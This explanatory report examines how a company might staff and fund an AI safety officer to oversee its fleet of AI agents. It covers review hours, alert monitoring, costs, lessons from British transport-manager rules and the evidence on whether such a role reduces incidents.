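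In a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers in the US and UK by the software company Asana, a third had no idea whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. A company can fix this quickly by giving all employees the same number to call.

Cisco, one of three companies that described their arrangements to Kell, encourages employees to build agents on its internal platform but requires a central team to approve each one. By mid-September 2026, roughly six weeks after the platform launched in August, the team had approved about 700. If the count began at the launch, that is more than 100 a week. At 40 hours per review, Cisco would need over 100 full-time reviewers, so it must be spending far less time on most of them.

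Workday, which sells business software, is closer to the model of owners with central support. It keeps a central record of its agents, using a product it also sells, but its chief technology officer, Gabe Monroy, says responsibility has to be delegated to the teams that run them. Intuit built its controls into the platform from the start. Its chief technology officer, Alex Balazs, recalls that the first napkin sketch of the system included a part for security, risk and fraud. These are the companies' own accounts, and none includes a figure for how many agent failures the arrangement has prevented.

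### Objections to a separate officer

Owners may stop feeling responsible once somebody else has "safety" in their job title. No study seems to have tested this directly, but Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They gave 1,261 finance and personnel managers documents with deliberate errors, labelled as the work of an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference. But among the 23% whose organisations listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts, managers who saw the "AI employee" label caught 16% fewer errors than those who saw "AI tool", and asked for further review 44% more often. They also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves and more to the AI.

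The effect appeared only in a subgroup of about 290 people, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It still suggests that people check less carefully when they can see that someone or something else could take the blame, as a safety officer could. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person who is responsible for its work, and setting review standards that prevent managers from escalating instead of checking. The distributor's register already names an owner for each agent. The officer should also return any request for a second opinion if the owner has not yet read the trace, and the distributor should avoid giving agents human names and job titles.

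Another objection is that the officer will take the blame for failures she could not have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they protect a system's reputation by taking the blame for it, even though they barely controlled it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that clogged. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. This misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later decided not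 to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports that CISOs face the same danger with AI and cites experts who say that authority must match accountability. The distributor's officer is better placed than the operators at Three Mile Island because she can read every trace, stop any agent and record her objection when an executive overrules her. British trucking has a further safeguard, set out in the Senior Traffic Commissioner's *Transport Managers* (2025): a transport manager whose employer keeps overriding her must object in writing and, if that fails, may have to resign rather than remain a manager in name only.

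The clerks at the approval gates are more exposed to blame than the officer. Suppose a clerk approves one harmful order among hundreds of good ones, at a gate where an audit found that reviewers caught only 14% of planted requests. The company knew this and kept relying on the gate. Any report on the incident should give the audit result next to the clerk's decision.

Business units will complain more often about delay, and their complaint is reasonable. If people would otherwise do an agent's 200 weekly tasks at ten minutes each and $40 an hour, a two-week review costs about $2,700. For the customer-service agent, with 5,000 tasks a week, it costs about $67,000. To justify that cost, such a review would have to prevent a $2 million loss about one time in 30. This is plausible for an agent that can leak customers' bank details but not for one that drafts notes, so low-tier agents get a decision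 in two days. Reviewers can also shorten the delay by starting while engineers are still building the agent. Central approval does not seem to have discouraged Cisco's staff, since the company says half of those with access to its platform were using it daily within two weeks.

Finally, software might monitor the agents. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) proposes a design in which software authorises, logs and can reverse every action an agent takes on its own. The targets include repairing faults in under a minute and avoiding more than 85% of incidents, but Goujon, an architect at IBM, states that none of the book's figures comes from measurement.

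The distributor's monitoring software already reads all 60,000 tasks a week, while people read 138 alerts and a sample of 300 other traces, less than 1% of the total. Better monitors could reduce the number of analysts needed, but a person would still have to decide how much risk the company should accept and tell the sales director that his agent must stay off.

### The officer's week

The hours below are for an ordinary week at the distributor, with two analysts working for the officer.

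| Duty | Officer | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Launch reviews and re-approvals | 10 | 24 |
| Alerts | 2 | 21 |
| Samples of unflagged tasks and dismissed alerts | 1 | 17 |
| Incidents, reviews and overdue repairs | 6 | 4 |
| Permissions, caps and planted approval requests | 4 | 4 |
| Register and searches for unknown agents | 1 | 4 |
| Drills and on-call arrangements | 2 | 2 |
| Meetings with owners, including disputes | 6 | 0 |
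| Measures and reports to executives and the board | 3 | 3 |
| Suppliers, contracts and legal questions | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **80** |

The review hours assume 12 high-tier agents at 40 hours each, 60 medium-tier agents at eight hours and 228 low-tier agents at one hour. Renewing every approval once a year takes 1,188 hours, or about 23 a week. If each agent also changes model once a year, and the stored tests halve the work of reviewing it again, that adds about 11 hours a week, for a total of 34.

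Incidents should take the officer only five to six hours a week on average. The distributor has about 24 a year, and Google's engineers spend six hours on an average one. Doubling that to 12 hours, because faults in agents are harder to reproduce, gives 288 hours a year. The hours are very uneven, though. When a serious incident fills the officer's whole week, the launch reviews have to wait.

### Staff and cost

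Holidays, sickness and courses leave about 44 working weeks a year, so 120 hours of work every week needs more than three people:

120 × 52 / (44 × 40) ≈ 3.5 full-time posts

The number of posts depends heavily on the monitor. The table uses the tiered thresholds, which produce 23 hours of alerts a week. With the single monitor, which produces 627 alerts a week, the distributor would need 2.4 more posts. Even at five minutes per alert instead of ten, analysts would spend 52 hours a week on mostly false alerts.

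Night cover could cost more than the officer's team, because a separate rota would need at least eight engineers, more than twice the team's size. According to an article published by USENIX, a computing association, many reliability teams may not have enough work to justify their size without on-call duty. To fill the time, one team often covered several unrelated services, which made the work harder to master. The distributor avoids a separate rota by using its existing IT rota, but it should pay for the extra duty. Google offers time off or cash, capped at a share of salary, and the cap also limits how much on-call work anyone takes on.

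With assumed salaries and benefits, a year's costs might be:

| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Safety officer | $200,000 |
| Two and a half analysts at $110,000 | $275,000 |
| Monitoring model at $3,000 a week | $156,000 |
| Extra on-call pay | $50,000 |
| **Central team** | **$681,000** |
| Approvals in business units: 200 hours a week at $40 | $416,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,097,000** |

Oversight costs about 35 cents per task. Paying people to do the same 60,000 weekly tasks at ten minutes each would cost $20.8 million a year, so oversight costs about 5% as much as the human labor. Having the monitor read only instructions and tool requests would save about $140,000.

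Published budgets are little help as a comparison. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 300 enterprise leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, in which an average of 6% of security budgets went to AI-agent risk. If the distributor spent $3 million a year on security, 6% would be $180,000, which would not cover the cost of the officer. But much of her work replaces checks that operations or compliance would otherwise do, so the money for her job should not all come from the security budget.

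Preventing ordinary incidents may not pay for the team. Suppose the distributor would have 48 incidents a year without the team and 24 with it, and each costs $20,000. The team then saves $480,000 a year, about $200,000 less than it costs. To make up the difference, it would also have to prevent one $2 million loss every ten years. A company whose agents cannot do that much damage should have a smaller team.

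### A firm with ten agents

At the distributor's average of 24 minutes per agent, a firm with ten agents and no specialist would need four hours of oversight a week. But a drill or a call to a supplier takes as long for ten agents as for 300, so a day a week is a safer estimate. British guidance for truck fleets shows the same pattern. *Become a transport manager*, on the government's website, recommends eight to 12 hours a week for six to ten vehicles, and a full-time manager plus another member of staff for more than 50.

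| Duty | Who does it | What the firm can buy |
|---|---|---|
| List the agents, their owners and their permissions | The operations manager, on one page | Help with the first search |
| Limit access and spending | The operations manager decides | An IT contractor sets the limits |
| Test before launch | The owner tries ordinary cases | A consultant tries misuse |
| Approve actions nobody can undo | Two employees | Nothing |
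| Watch the agents | The operations manager reads alerts | Monitoring software |
| Stop an agent | Any employee | Night cover from an IT support firm |
| Restore lost data | The operations manager attends a test every quarter | Separate backups |
| Accept a risk | The managing director | Nothing |

The firm can drop the error budget and the incident rate. At the distributor's rate it would have less than one incident a year, so it would learn almost nothing from the figures. If the operations manager owns most of the agents, somebody else, such as the finance manager, should be able to stop them.

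Several small firms could share a part-time officer. The Senior Traffic Commissioner allows a hired-in transport manager to serve at most four operators, with no more than 50 vehicles between them, under a contract that lists the manager's tasks. A consultancy cannot supply the manager as part of a package. These are good rules to copy, but if four firms use the same model and it fails, all four will need the officer at once, which rarely happens to transport managers. Each firm therefore needs an employee who can stop its agents without the officer.

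### Thousands of agents

For 3,000 agents, ten times the distributor's team would be 35 posts, but some of the work grows more slowly than the number of agents. A random sample of 300 traces can put as low an upper limit on the estimated breach rate in a large fleet as in a small one, although the same rate means ten times as many breaches. Many agents will be near copies of one another, so reviewers can examine the shared design once and then check only the differences.

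Alerts grow with the number of tasks. Ten times the distributor's 138 alerts would take 230 hours a week to read, which is work for nearly seven posts. Approvals would take even more time, at 2,000 hours a week across the business units, or full-time work for 50 people. A company of this size therefore gains a great deal from making actions reversible, because each approval gate it removes saves time thousands of times.

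The officer of such a fleet cannot know every agent, so she would need a deputy in each large division to review medium-tier agents and follow up on repairs. The central team would stay responsible for the register, the monitor and the high-tier reviews. The deputies should report to her rather than to the division's head. A separate on-call rota would still be hard to justify, because at the distributor's incident rate the fleet would need about 9,000 agents to average one incident per 12-hour shift.

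### The skills the officer needs

The officer must be able to read a trace and see where the agent exceeded its authority. She needs enough statistics to know that a rise from six incidents to ten may be due to chance, and enough knowledge of permissions to notice when an engineer's proposed limit would not work. She does not need to be a programmer if one of her analysts is. She also has to write refusals clearly enough for an angry sales director to understand them.

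Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire told ITPro about a ten-month trial of GPT-4 with 45 security analysts. He said the new skills were mostly practical. Staff learned to split work into small steps they could check, to ask for evidence instead of conclusions, and to notice when a model was confident but wrong. GPT-4 is now an old model and only answered questions in this trial, but these skills matter more when the software can act.

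British regulators expect more of a transport manager than a certificate. The Senior Traffic Commissioner says the manager should be close enough to drivers to influence their behaviour and senior enough to influence how the company uses its resources. An AI safety officer who knows only policy would struggle to influence engineers, and a junior engineer in the job would find it hard to get money for repairs. The distributor could test candidates by giving them the trace of the split glove order and asking them to find what is wrong. It could then ask them to explain to the purchasing manager why his agent must stay off.

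### Whether the role reduces incidents

No published study appears to show that appointing a safety officer for agents reduces incidents. The closest figures come from surveys by firms that sell AI controls or advice on them. In EY's survey, organisations with a full set of controls were more likely to have stopped every wrong action. But the survey compared organisations by their controls, not by whether they had a safety officer, and well-run companies may have better controls and also have fewer failures for other reasons.

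A simple comparison of companies with and without an officer could make the role look harmful. Companies are more likely to appoint one after a bad incident or when they run many agents, and a good officer finds breaches that nobody counted before. Many companies also cannot tell which incidents an agent caused. In the Arkose survey that Stojan cites, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

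The evidence is better for some of the duties. The trial of in-cab recorders supports paying someone to act on what a monitor finds, because risky driving clearly fell only when supervisors coached the drivers. The trial does not show whether that person should be a separate officer, a CISO or an owner.

A large company could test whether safety officers reduce incidents by appointing them in a randomly chosen half of its divisions and having one outside team count incidents in every division. The distributor is too small for this test. If each half of its fleet started with 12 incidents a year and the officer cut that to six in one half, the distributor would need nearly four years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with ten times as many agents could finish in about five months, before its models had changed much.
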